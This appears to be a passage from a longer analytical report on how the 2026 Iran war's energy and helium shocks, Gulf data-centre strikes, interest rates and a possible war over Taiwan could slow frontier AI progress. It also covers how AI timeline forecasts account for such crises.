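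Prices also rose unevenly. In April the market analyst Bogdan Maioreanu said in Capital's *Conflictul din Orientul Mijlociu ar putea încetini temporar adoptarea generală a AI* that the conflict had raised European gas prices by more than 59%, while American prices had stayed stable. Gas provides about 40% of the power for American data centres, according to Hindustan Times' March column *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two*. Frontier AI companies, most of them American, were therefore fairly well protected from the increase. Maioreanu expected some computing to move from Europe to the United States and crowd the data centres there.

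The figure of 2 to 6% covers developing models, not running them for customers. It therefore doesn't fully answer Asad Dossani, a finance professor who argued in Financial Express (2026) that a long energy shock could make widespread use of AI uneconomical. But his argument depends on how much energy adds to the price of an AI service, and he gave no estimate of that.

### Helium and chips

Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers during production. Helium is a by-product of natural gas, and Qatar normally provides about a third of the world's supply. By March, Iranian strikes had led Qatar to halt production at Ras Laffan, its main gas complex. Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's high-end chips, buys most of its helium from Qatar. The Hindustan Times column warned that chip output could take months to recover.

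The Indian Express' *West Asia war has exposed the fragility of our trillion-dollar AI investment*, also from March, called a helium crisis unlikely. Chipmakers could afford to pay more and find other suppliers, leaving poorer buyers short. The column described energy as the greater concern, because South Korea and Taiwan import much of their fuel from the Gulf. Two South Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, make nearly 80% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

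South Korea reportedly had enough helium to last until June. Its exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Wall Street Journal report. This suggests that the shortage had not badly hurt its chip plants. Taiwan and South Korea also supplied almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware, according to the IMF's October forecast, as reported in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). AI companies had also kept buying through the chip shortage of 2020–2023.

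Export figures measure money rather than chips, however. Memory prices had already risen severalfold before the war, because manufacturers had moved production from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind. If a product's price doubles and the number sold falls by a tenth, revenue still rises by 80%. The export figures therefore rule out a collapse in chip production but not a modest loss, and high prices mean AI companies got fewer chips for their money. Stocks of energy are also falling. The IMF warned in October that they were nearing levels at which prices could jump, which would hurt Asian chip plants more than American data centres.

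### Data centres and money in the Gulf

Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Maioreanu wrote that incidents in the region had temporarily disrupted cloud services. The strikes matter more for their effect on future data-centre construction than for the computing they interrupted. Gulf governments had attracted AI companies with cheap energy and large investment funds, but Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described data centres as "large, juicy targets".

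Maioreanu also said that companies were moving some Gulf projects to India, South-East Asia or northern Europe, but named none of them. According to the article in Transformer, the large American cloud companies were unlikely to leave the Gulf altogether, but one analyst it quoted thought that companies might speed up projects in similar places if the risks in the Gulf kept rising. A company that moves a project has to obtain new land, permits and a grid connection. Existing data centres have little spare capacity to make up for the delay, since the vacancy rate in the main metropolitan markets was 1.4% at the end of 2025.

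The Gulf also funds AI, and some estimates put its long-term pledges at $2 trillion, according to the Hindustan Times column. In the spring, three Gulf states were reviewing their national funds' investments, although Saudi Arabia and the Emirates said their long-term plans had not changed. Their economies have since worsened. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports that the IMF expects output in 2026 to fall by 3.3% in Saudi Arabia, 3.9% in the Emirates and 15.6% in Qatar. Their funds could invest less as a result, but so far there is evidence only of a review, not of cancelled deals.

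### Military demand

War could also speed up AI by increasing military demand for it. Maioreanu thought this was happening, with armed forces using more AI for surveillance, analysis and decision support, and more money going into autonomous weapons and cyber operations. The claim is plausible, but Maioreanu gave no figures.

Even a large rise in military spending on AI would mostly affect adoption and the direction of research, at least at first, because armies often buy systems that companies have already developed and adapt them. The American research office had recruited most of the country's leading physicists before the United States entered the Second World War, but no comparable recruitment of AI researchers has followed the attack on Iran. Commercial spending on AI is also so large that military orders would need to be enormous to change the pace at the frontier.

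### The predicted slowdown

In April, Dossani wrote that "all signs" pointed to a short-term slowdown in AI and that 30 to 50% of American data centre projects would be delayed or cancelled. Dossani attributed this figure to unnamed "industry estimates" and blamed local opposition and weak demand as well as the war. Maioreanu expected the war to slow the general adoption of AI for a while. According to the Hindustan Times column, cloud companies and Nvidia would suffer most, while laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic could postpone training new models and sell the ones they had.

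AI spending kept growing. On 1 December the credit rating agency Moody's forecast that the five largest American cloud companies and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, would spend $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to RYT9's *มูดี้ส์คาดยอดใช้จ่าย AI พุ่งแตะ 1 ล้านล้านดอลล์*, a Thai news report. Some projects may still have stalled, since total spending can rise while many sites fall behind. Adoption showed no clear sign of weakening either, and McKinsey's surveys showed firms extending their use of AI between 2025 and 2026.

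Economists had also worried about the whole economy, and their forecasts are easier to check. The April forecasts below come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026), and the July forecast comes from Business Today's *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF*.

| IMF forecast | What it assumed about the war | World growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April, main forecast | Limited war, with disruption fading by the middle of 2026 | 3.1% |
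| April, adverse scenario | Energy prices in line with market conditions in late March | 2.5% |
| April, severe scenario | Energy disruption lasting into 2027, with higher inflation expectations and tighter credit | About 2% |
| July | Tensions and oil prices easing | 3.0% |
| October | Strait of Hormuz closed until March 2027 | 3.1% |

By October the closure looked set to last into 2027, as in the severe scenario, but the growth forecast was the same as the one for a limited war. In August the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, had said that the world had weathered the energy shock "better than we feared", according to Outlook Business' *Global economy in tug of war between oil shock and AI boom*.

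The IMF called AI "a key engine of growth that has helped offset the economic drag" from the war, as quoted in The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). But most of the protection against the oil shock came from other sources. The IMF estimated that closing the strait would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had adapted. The loss fell to about 0.3 points because Gulf producers rerouted some of their output, other countries pumped more oil, governments and companies drew down their stocks, and the world economy needed less oil than it used to. AI investment therefore had a much smaller loss to offset.

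The IMF also found that world trade grew by 8.3% between 2023 and 2025, and would have grown by only 4.6% without AI-related goods. Trade in AI goods rose by 29%, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026), a news agency report. AI goods account for 3.7 of the 8.3 points, or about 45% of the growth, but they make up just over a tenth of world goods trade, according to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. These figures end before the war, so they show how strong the AI boom already was but don't cover how it responded.

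The IMF's findings are mainly about AI's effect on the economy during the war. They are also indirect evidence that companies did not cut AI investment sharply, since it could hardly have supported growth if they had. The benefits went mostly to a few places. The United States and China accounted for more than three-quarters of net imports of AI equipment in 2025, while energy importers outside the AI supply chain suffered most from the shock and gained little from the boom.

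### Borrowing costs and the risk of a bust

The war's greatest threat to AI is probably financial. Higher energy prices raise inflation, which the IMF expects to reach 4.7% worldwide in 2026, and central banks respond by raising interest rates or keeping them high. Government borrowing costs have also risen sharply in recent months, partly because investors are worried about public debt.

Higher interest rates affect AI companies partly by making loans more expensive. According to Moody's Ratings, the six companies generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June 2026, about $156 billion less than they are expected to spend this year. If they borrowed the difference, an extra percentage point of interest would cost them about $1.6 billion a year, or 0.2% of their spending.

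Higher interest rates also reduce the value investors put on distant profits. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today, and at 6% it is worth about $56. A one-point rise therefore takes about 9% off the value of profits expected in 2036, even if the business itself doesn't change. AI companies are more exposed to this than most, because investors expect much of the return on today's data centres to come years from now.

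Economists at Moody's Analytics warned that a long war could "puncture" the AI boom (Geo News, 2026). They argued that higher energy prices and tighter credit would raise operating costs and interest rates, adding to doubts about whether AI businesses can be profitable in the long run. The interest rate argument is more convincing, since energy is a small share of the cost of developing models.

Those doubts would exist without a war. In November Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's Analytics, compared the American AI industry's expected revenue with the revenue it needs to cover its costs and give shareholders and lenders an adequate return. The table gives the estimates reported by 金融界's *AI放缓将冲击股债？* (2026), a Chinese financial news article.

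| Year | Expected revenue | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Over $200 billion | Slightly less than expected revenue |
| 2030 | $660 billion | Nearly $780 billion |
| 2036 | $1.4 trillion | About $1.2 trillion |

Revenue would have to grow by about 40% a year to reach $780 billion in 2030, and Zandi expects about 35%. The forecast is therefore for a few lean years in a growing industry, and it depends on small differences between large, uncertain numbers. Investors may not wait for the better years. "Investors were right about the economic potential of the internet", Zandi said in *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist* (Pringle, 2026), but many still lost money. The research firm run by the market strategist Ed Yardeni disagrees, and thinks investors already overprice the risk that AI construction will stall.

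News reports differ on how much damage the IMF thinks a bust in AI investment would do. Geo News reports that it could cut world output by 0.4% by 2028. The news agency report puts the loss at 1.1%, and at 1.8% in the United States, if investment falls sharply and asset prices drop steeply. The Chinese article based on the Wall Street Journal says a bust could take up to 1.3 percentage points off world growth in 2028. The IMF published two reports that week, so the 0.4% figure may come from a milder scenario without a market crash. None of these figures is a forecast, and an IMF official said that even the sharp fall was unlikely to cause a global recession. The IMF also modelled a case in which AI investment pays off unusually well, which would raise world output by 0.6% by 2029.

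On the day in October when the IMF published its outlook, South Korea's main share index fell 5.5% as investors sold AI-related shares, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The same week, two Australian data centre companies suspended plans to sell shares to the public, citing volatile markets. Investors worried about borrowing costs, which the war had helped raise, but also about whether AI laboratories could make a profit, so if a bust came, it would be hard to say how much of it the war had caused.

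A bust would hurt some companies much more than others. In the 1930s, American firms that paid for research out of their own earnings kept going, while independent inventors lost their backers. Google and Microsoft resemble the firms that funded their own research. Companies that rely on lenders, such as CoreWeave, or on investors, such as the AI laboratories, are more exposed. CoreWeave's bonds fell during the October sell-off.

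By the rough conversion from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, a bust that halved AI funding for two years would set the frontier back by about eight months. The delay could be longer now, because frontier research needs much more capital than it did in the decade the survey covered.

### Capability in November 2026

None of this had shown up in test results by late 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, reached a record 174 in November with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that the new record was above that trend.

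The acceleration at Anthropic that METR measured began in October 2025, months before the war, so the war cannot have started it. But if progress was already speeding up for other reasons, the war could have slowed it and still left scores above the old trend. At 14 points a year, a month's delay would lower the score by only about one point, far less than the ordinary year-to-year variation that Farmer and Lafond's work would suggest for a technology improving this fast.

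Timing is a larger problem. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 little more than eight months after the war began. Before releasing a model, a company has to build or rent data centres, obtain and install the chips, train the model and test it. OpenAI spent about seven months just testing and adjusting GPT-4. Companies therefore built the models of 2026 mostly with chips and data centres they had paid for or ordered before the attack on Iran.

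Suppose that in March 2026 a company was about to start building a data centre that would take two years, and the war delayed construction by six months. The site would open in September 2028 instead of March. If training and testing then took eight months, the first model from the site would appear in May 2029 instead of November 2028, so the delay would not affect test scores until the end of 2028. In practice the company might rent capacity elsewhere and lose less than six months.

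A chip shortage would have a quicker effect. Chips take several months to make, package and install, so if plants had run short of helium in the summer of 2026, data centres would have received fewer chips around the end of the year and the models of 2027 would have been worse. Cuts in investment would probably take longest to have an effect, because companies tend to finish sites already under construction. Slow progress in 2027 would still be hard to attribute to the war, because OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed training in the autumn of 2026 for safety reasons.

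## A war over Taiwan and how AI forecasts treat crises

A war over Taiwan would threaten chip plants themselves, whereas the energy shock of 2026 threatened chipmakers' supplies of helium and fuel. TSMC, which makes nearly all of Nvidia's high-end chips, has most of its plants on the island. China claims Taiwan, and its law allows it to use force as a last resort to prevent formal independence.

### Why Taiwan matters so much

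TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that TSMC makes around 90% of the leading-edge chips used for AI. Another think tank, ITIF (2025), puts Taiwan's share of world capacity for the most complex logic chips, which do the calculating, at 92%, compared with none for the United States in 2022. Taiwan makes only 18% of all chips. Higher figures, such as the Council's 68%, appear to count only chips made under contract for other companies.

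Few companies could replace TSMC. According to the Hoover Institution (2023), only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could mass-produce logic chips below 10 nanometres, a label for recent generations of manufacturing. Nvidia used Samsung for its 2020 gaming cards.

TSMC is also building plants abroad. According to *Semiconductor tariffs as policy whiplash*, its planned American investment reached $165 billion in March 2025. The trade site TechPowerUp reported that overseas plants would provide about 10% of TSMC's total capacity. The company has since said that about 30% of its most advanced capacity will eventually be in Arizona. By either measure, most of TSMC's capacity will stay in Taiwan for years.

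### Chips in use, chips on order and later growth

A war would not immediately affect the chips already in data centres outside the region. Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's lobby group, said in ChinaTalk's 2022 interview *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* that "you only have the chips you already have". AI companies could keep training models on those chips and could also move chips from serving customers to research, so a shortage might slow the adoption of AI before it slowed progress in capabilities.

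A war over Taiwan would first cut companies off from chips they had ordered that were still in Taiwanese plants. In 2025, even wafers from TSMC's Arizona plant still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory. Companies would therefore run short of chips within months, and some new data centres would open half empty.

The loss of later growth would be much larger. If the world's stock of AI compute normally doubles every year, 20 months without new chips would leave it at less than a third of what it would have been. In practice, Samsung, Intel and the Arizona plants would keep supplying some chips, so the shortfall would be smaller.

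The effect on capability depends on how much progress comes from compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its scenario *AI 2027* that about half of past progress came from more compute and half from better algorithms, as quoted in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* If compute stopped growing for 20 months and algorithms kept improving at their old rate, progress would halve, leaving the frontier about ten months behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay would probably be longer, because progress in algorithms also depends on compute.

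If chip production then resumed its old growth rate, the ten months would be a level shift. The slope would change only if replacement plants expanded more slowly than TSMC would have, year after year.

### From 20 months to 15 years

In a 2023 working paper for the US International Trade Commission, Jones and colleagues estimated that a major disruption to the chip trade with Taiwan could raise American logic-chip prices by 59%, according to ITIF. A fixed budget would then buy 37% fewer chips. The 59% is an average over all logic chips, and AI developers depend on the ones for which Taiwan is hardest to replace.

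Other estimates give a length of time. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes 20 months for other firms to catch up with TSMC. The post takes this figure from another report without explaining its basis, so it is hard to judge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, expected a war to cut TSMC's output for AI for many years, and in a later discussion put the resulting delay to advanced AI at a few years. The longest estimates come from ChinaTalk. Even a brief attack could cause a long disruption, according to a researcher at the bureau that runs Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six large plants. Tom's Hardware reports that this researcher thought a single missile hitting the park could cut world output by 6 to 10%.

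| Source | What Taiwan loses | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Report cited in the LessWrong post | TSMC's production | 20 months for other firms to catch up |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | TSMC's production | Advanced AI delayed by a few years |
| Hsinchu researcher | Plants hit by one missile | No new iPhones for several years |
| Breckenfeld, in ChinaTalk | Plants and engineers | Industry "a decade behind, at least" |
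| ChinaTalk's introduction | The whole chip industry | World production at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years |

These figures measure different things, because matching TSMC's best methods is a separate task from building enough plants to match its output. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed the steps between the two. Nvidia would have to bid for production capacity at Samsung, and Samsung would have to get out of existing contracts. Engineers would then need to adapt the chip designs to Samsung's process and fix early manufacturing faults, and new plants would have to absorb the rest of TSMC's customers. Investors might hesitate to fund those plants until they knew whether the war would spread.

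The 15-year estimate is the least convincing. ChinaTalk's introduction gives no calculation for it, and since Taiwan makes 18% of the world's chips, losing its plants alone could not take production back two decades. The estimate makes sense only if plants elsewhere cannot run without Taiwanese materials and parts. They do partly depend on them, but manufacturers would have strong reasons to find substitutes. Breckenfeld's estimate of a decade depends on losing the engineers as well as the buildings. Hassan Khan, the other guest in the interview, expected some people with TSMC's expertise to leave and take it to plants in other countries, though only after a delay.

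A few years therefore seems the most plausible estimate for AI chips, though the margin of error is wide. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought Apple would outbid Nvidia for scarce capacity. Nvidia's data centre business has since grown enormously, so AI companies might now get first claim on the remaining capacity, leaving makers of phones and cars short.

*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation RAND, found that the United States would generally have no good options in a Taiwan crisis without earlier investment in other plants.

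China would probably not gain the lost production. Yadav and Reason, who studied for the Bristol AI Safety Centre how Taiwan might protect its chip industry, note that the most advanced machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, might not work for even a day without skilled staff. They think Taiwan is unlikely to blow up its own plants but could quietly sabotage equipment such as photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern. Even with intact plants, China would need parts and engineers from countries that had just imposed sanctions on it.

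### What scarcity did in China

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of how a chip shortage affects frontier AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and barred Americans from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips.

Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading chip that exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and in October 2023 the United States banned that too. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote low-level code to work around the slow connections, stored many numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, and used a design that activates only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of GPT-4's total.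 The model came close to the best American general-purpose models of 2024 on many tests.

DeepSeek's work is fairly good evidence that scarcity pushed Chinese researchers towards efficiency. It is weaker evidence that the controls produced new ideas, since American laboratories were already using similar designs to save money. The low cost of the final training run also excludes the cost of the experiments that led to it.

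Chinese developers did not fall further behind the frontier under the controls. Chinese companies took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek then released a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, also estimates that the leading Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind.

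The controls may have had an effect even if the gap is only a few months, because without them Chinese laboratories might have caught up completely. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A lack of compute had also held back some Chinese developers before 2022. According to Yadav and Reason, Huawei trained a 200-billion-parameter model using about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for the slightly smaller GPT-3, although another Chinese company, Inspur, used more than OpenAI. Huawei was a special case because American rules had cut it off from TSMC in 2020.

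There are two reasons to expect a war over Taiwan to do more damage than the controls did. First, under the controls, Chinese companies could still use chips they had stockpiled, rented abroad or bought from smugglers. Second, American developers kept advancing, and Chinese developers could read American research, see which approaches worked and train on the answers of American models. If a war stopped the chip supply for everyone, the leading laboratories would have no one more advanced to learn from.

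Chinese chipmaking is a better guide to how long rebuilding takes. Lawfare says its rapid expansion has had mixed results despite heavy state support. Samsung and Intel could move faster because they can buy ASML's best machines and already make advanced chips.

AI companies could also fall back on older kinds of chip, which Yadav and Reason estimate could raise the cost of training by up to 10 to 20 times. The cost of the largest training runs has been rising about 3.5-fold a year, so an increase of that size equals roughly two years of growth in spending. This assumes companies could get enough older chips and investors would pay much more for a model no better than the last one.

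### Forecasts that assume no disruption

AI forecasts often exclude such events by design. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Because this assumes no great war or catastrophic pandemic, the date without that assumption should be somewhat later.

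The survey asked other respondents a similar question without that instruction, about when machines would be able to carry out every occupation. Their 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues mention expected disruption as one possible reason for the gap of nearly 70 years. Other possible reasons are that these respondents had first thought through specific jobs, and that the two groups understood "tasks" and "occupations" differently.

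Disruption can explain only a small part of the gap. For it to explain the whole gap, respondents would have had to expect crises to delay progress by many decades, whereas even pessimistic estimates of the delay from a war over Taiwan are about 15 years. The comparison therefore can't show how much AI researchers worry about crises. A survey could measure this by giving a random half of its respondents the same question without the instruction.

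### Multiplying the chances

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included crises directly in their forecast. They wrote their paper for a contest about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the contest defined as roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to go right for AGI to arrive by 2043, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates to get 0.4%. Five concern technology, such as inventing the algorithms (60%) and running AGI for less than $25 an hour (16%). The other five concern avoiding events that would derail progress, including regulation and delays that AI itself causes.

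Three of these five are about outside crises. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 70% chance that war would not derail AGI, 90% for pandemics and 95% for severe depressions. The figure for war came from a 40% chance of a severe war, combined with a 75% chance that such a war would push AGI past the deadline:

chance that war does not derail AGI = 1 − 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.70

The safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that a war between China and Taiwan would make AGI harder to build but not impossible, so the forecast should add up delays instead of multiplying chances of success. Suppose five independent quantities are each as likely to be above average as below it. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is 1 in 2, because a high value can make up for a low one. Similarly, very good algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips.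 Christiano also wanted the list to include things that might speed AGI up. He thought disruptions probably slow technology on balance, but that the uncertainty they add also tends to raise very small probabilities.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had never treated war as making AGI impossible. Their 70% was the chance that war would not delay AGI beyond 2043, and they thought most wars would not. They had put the risk fairly high because their other estimates implied that AGI, if it came by 2043 at all, would probably come close to that year, so a delay of a few years would often push it past 2043. They agreed that crises would matter much less if AGI were easy to build, and in their paper they advise readers who expect it within five to ten years to lower the odds of derailment.

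The reply addresses the charge about impossibility but not the complaint about one-sidedness. The Second World War sped up some fields through the American research office, and the list has no entry for an emergency programme of that kind. The 10% risk from pandemics also looks high beside COVID-19, which probably delayed AI research by between two weeks and two months. Only a far deadlier disease or a very tight deadline would justify that figure.

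The three crisis factors affect the forecast less than the dispute suggests. Their product is 0.60, so removing them would raise the result from 0.4% to about 0.7%. The forecast is low mainly because of its technical estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought their main disagreement with Christiano was about how quickly AI would improve itself.

### What a delay does to a forecast date

The LessWrong post's writer accepts that a forecasting model may leave out wars, but thinks forecasters should say so clearly and estimate how likely such events are. The writer found few who did, and noted that the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts did not mention a conflict. When the post appeared, traders on the prediction site Manifold gave about a 22% chance that China would invade Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% that it would do so before 2030. The writer thought the 22% figure was a bit high.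 The markets seem to leave out blockades, which could stop chip exports without an invasion.

How much a possible crisis changes a forecast depends on which summary statistic people read. Suppose a forecaster's dates for an AI milestone form a bell curve around 2030 with a standard deviation of two years, and there is a 10% chance of a crisis that delays the milestone by 20 months. The mean moves later by the chance times the delay, which is 0.10 × 20 = 2 months.

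| Crisis added to the forecast | Mean | Median | Chance of arriving more than three years after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2030 | 7% |
| 10% chance of a 20-month delay | 2 months later | Just under 2 months later | 9% |
| 10% chance of a 15-year delay | 18 months later | About 3 months later | 16% |

The 20-month delay hardly moves the median, and would not move it at all if the forecaster were certain of the date. Even a 15-year setback moves the median by only about three months, because it has only a 10% chance of happening. Forecasters usually report medians, so a forecast that includes a severe war can look almost the same as one that leaves it out. Readers would learn more from the probability of a very late arrival.

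### Less time for a crisis to intervene

A crisis can delay a milestone only if the crisis happens first, so it has less effect on shorter forecasts. Suppose a war over Taiwan has a 5% chance of starting each year and would delay AI milestones by 20 months. For a milestone ten years away, the chance of a war beforehand is about 40%, which adds eight months to the mean forecast. For a milestone two years away, the chance is about 10%, which adds two months. The Manifold prices imply a chance of more than 10% a year, which would roughly double these figures.

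Forecast AI timelines shortened considerably during 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the forecasters expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

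If these estimates are right, a 5% annual chance of war over Taiwan would add at most about a month to the mean forecast. The delay would probably be shorter, because companies would build 2027's systems largely with chips they had already installed. A war in autumn 2027 would come too late to change much.

But the forecasters may be wrong, and the risk of a crisis grows with each additional year. Most of that risk therefore falls in cases where progress is already slower than expected, so a forecaster who allows for wars should mainly extend the late end of the range and barely change the early end.

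Faster AI progress could also make a war more likely. The LessWrong writer thought that a sudden leap in AI would probably raise the risk of conflict, and in the original *AI 2027* scenario China considers invading or blockading Taiwan because of the American lead in compute. AI would have helped cause such a war, so it would not be an outside shock, and the yearly odds of a war over other matters would be a poor guide to its timing.
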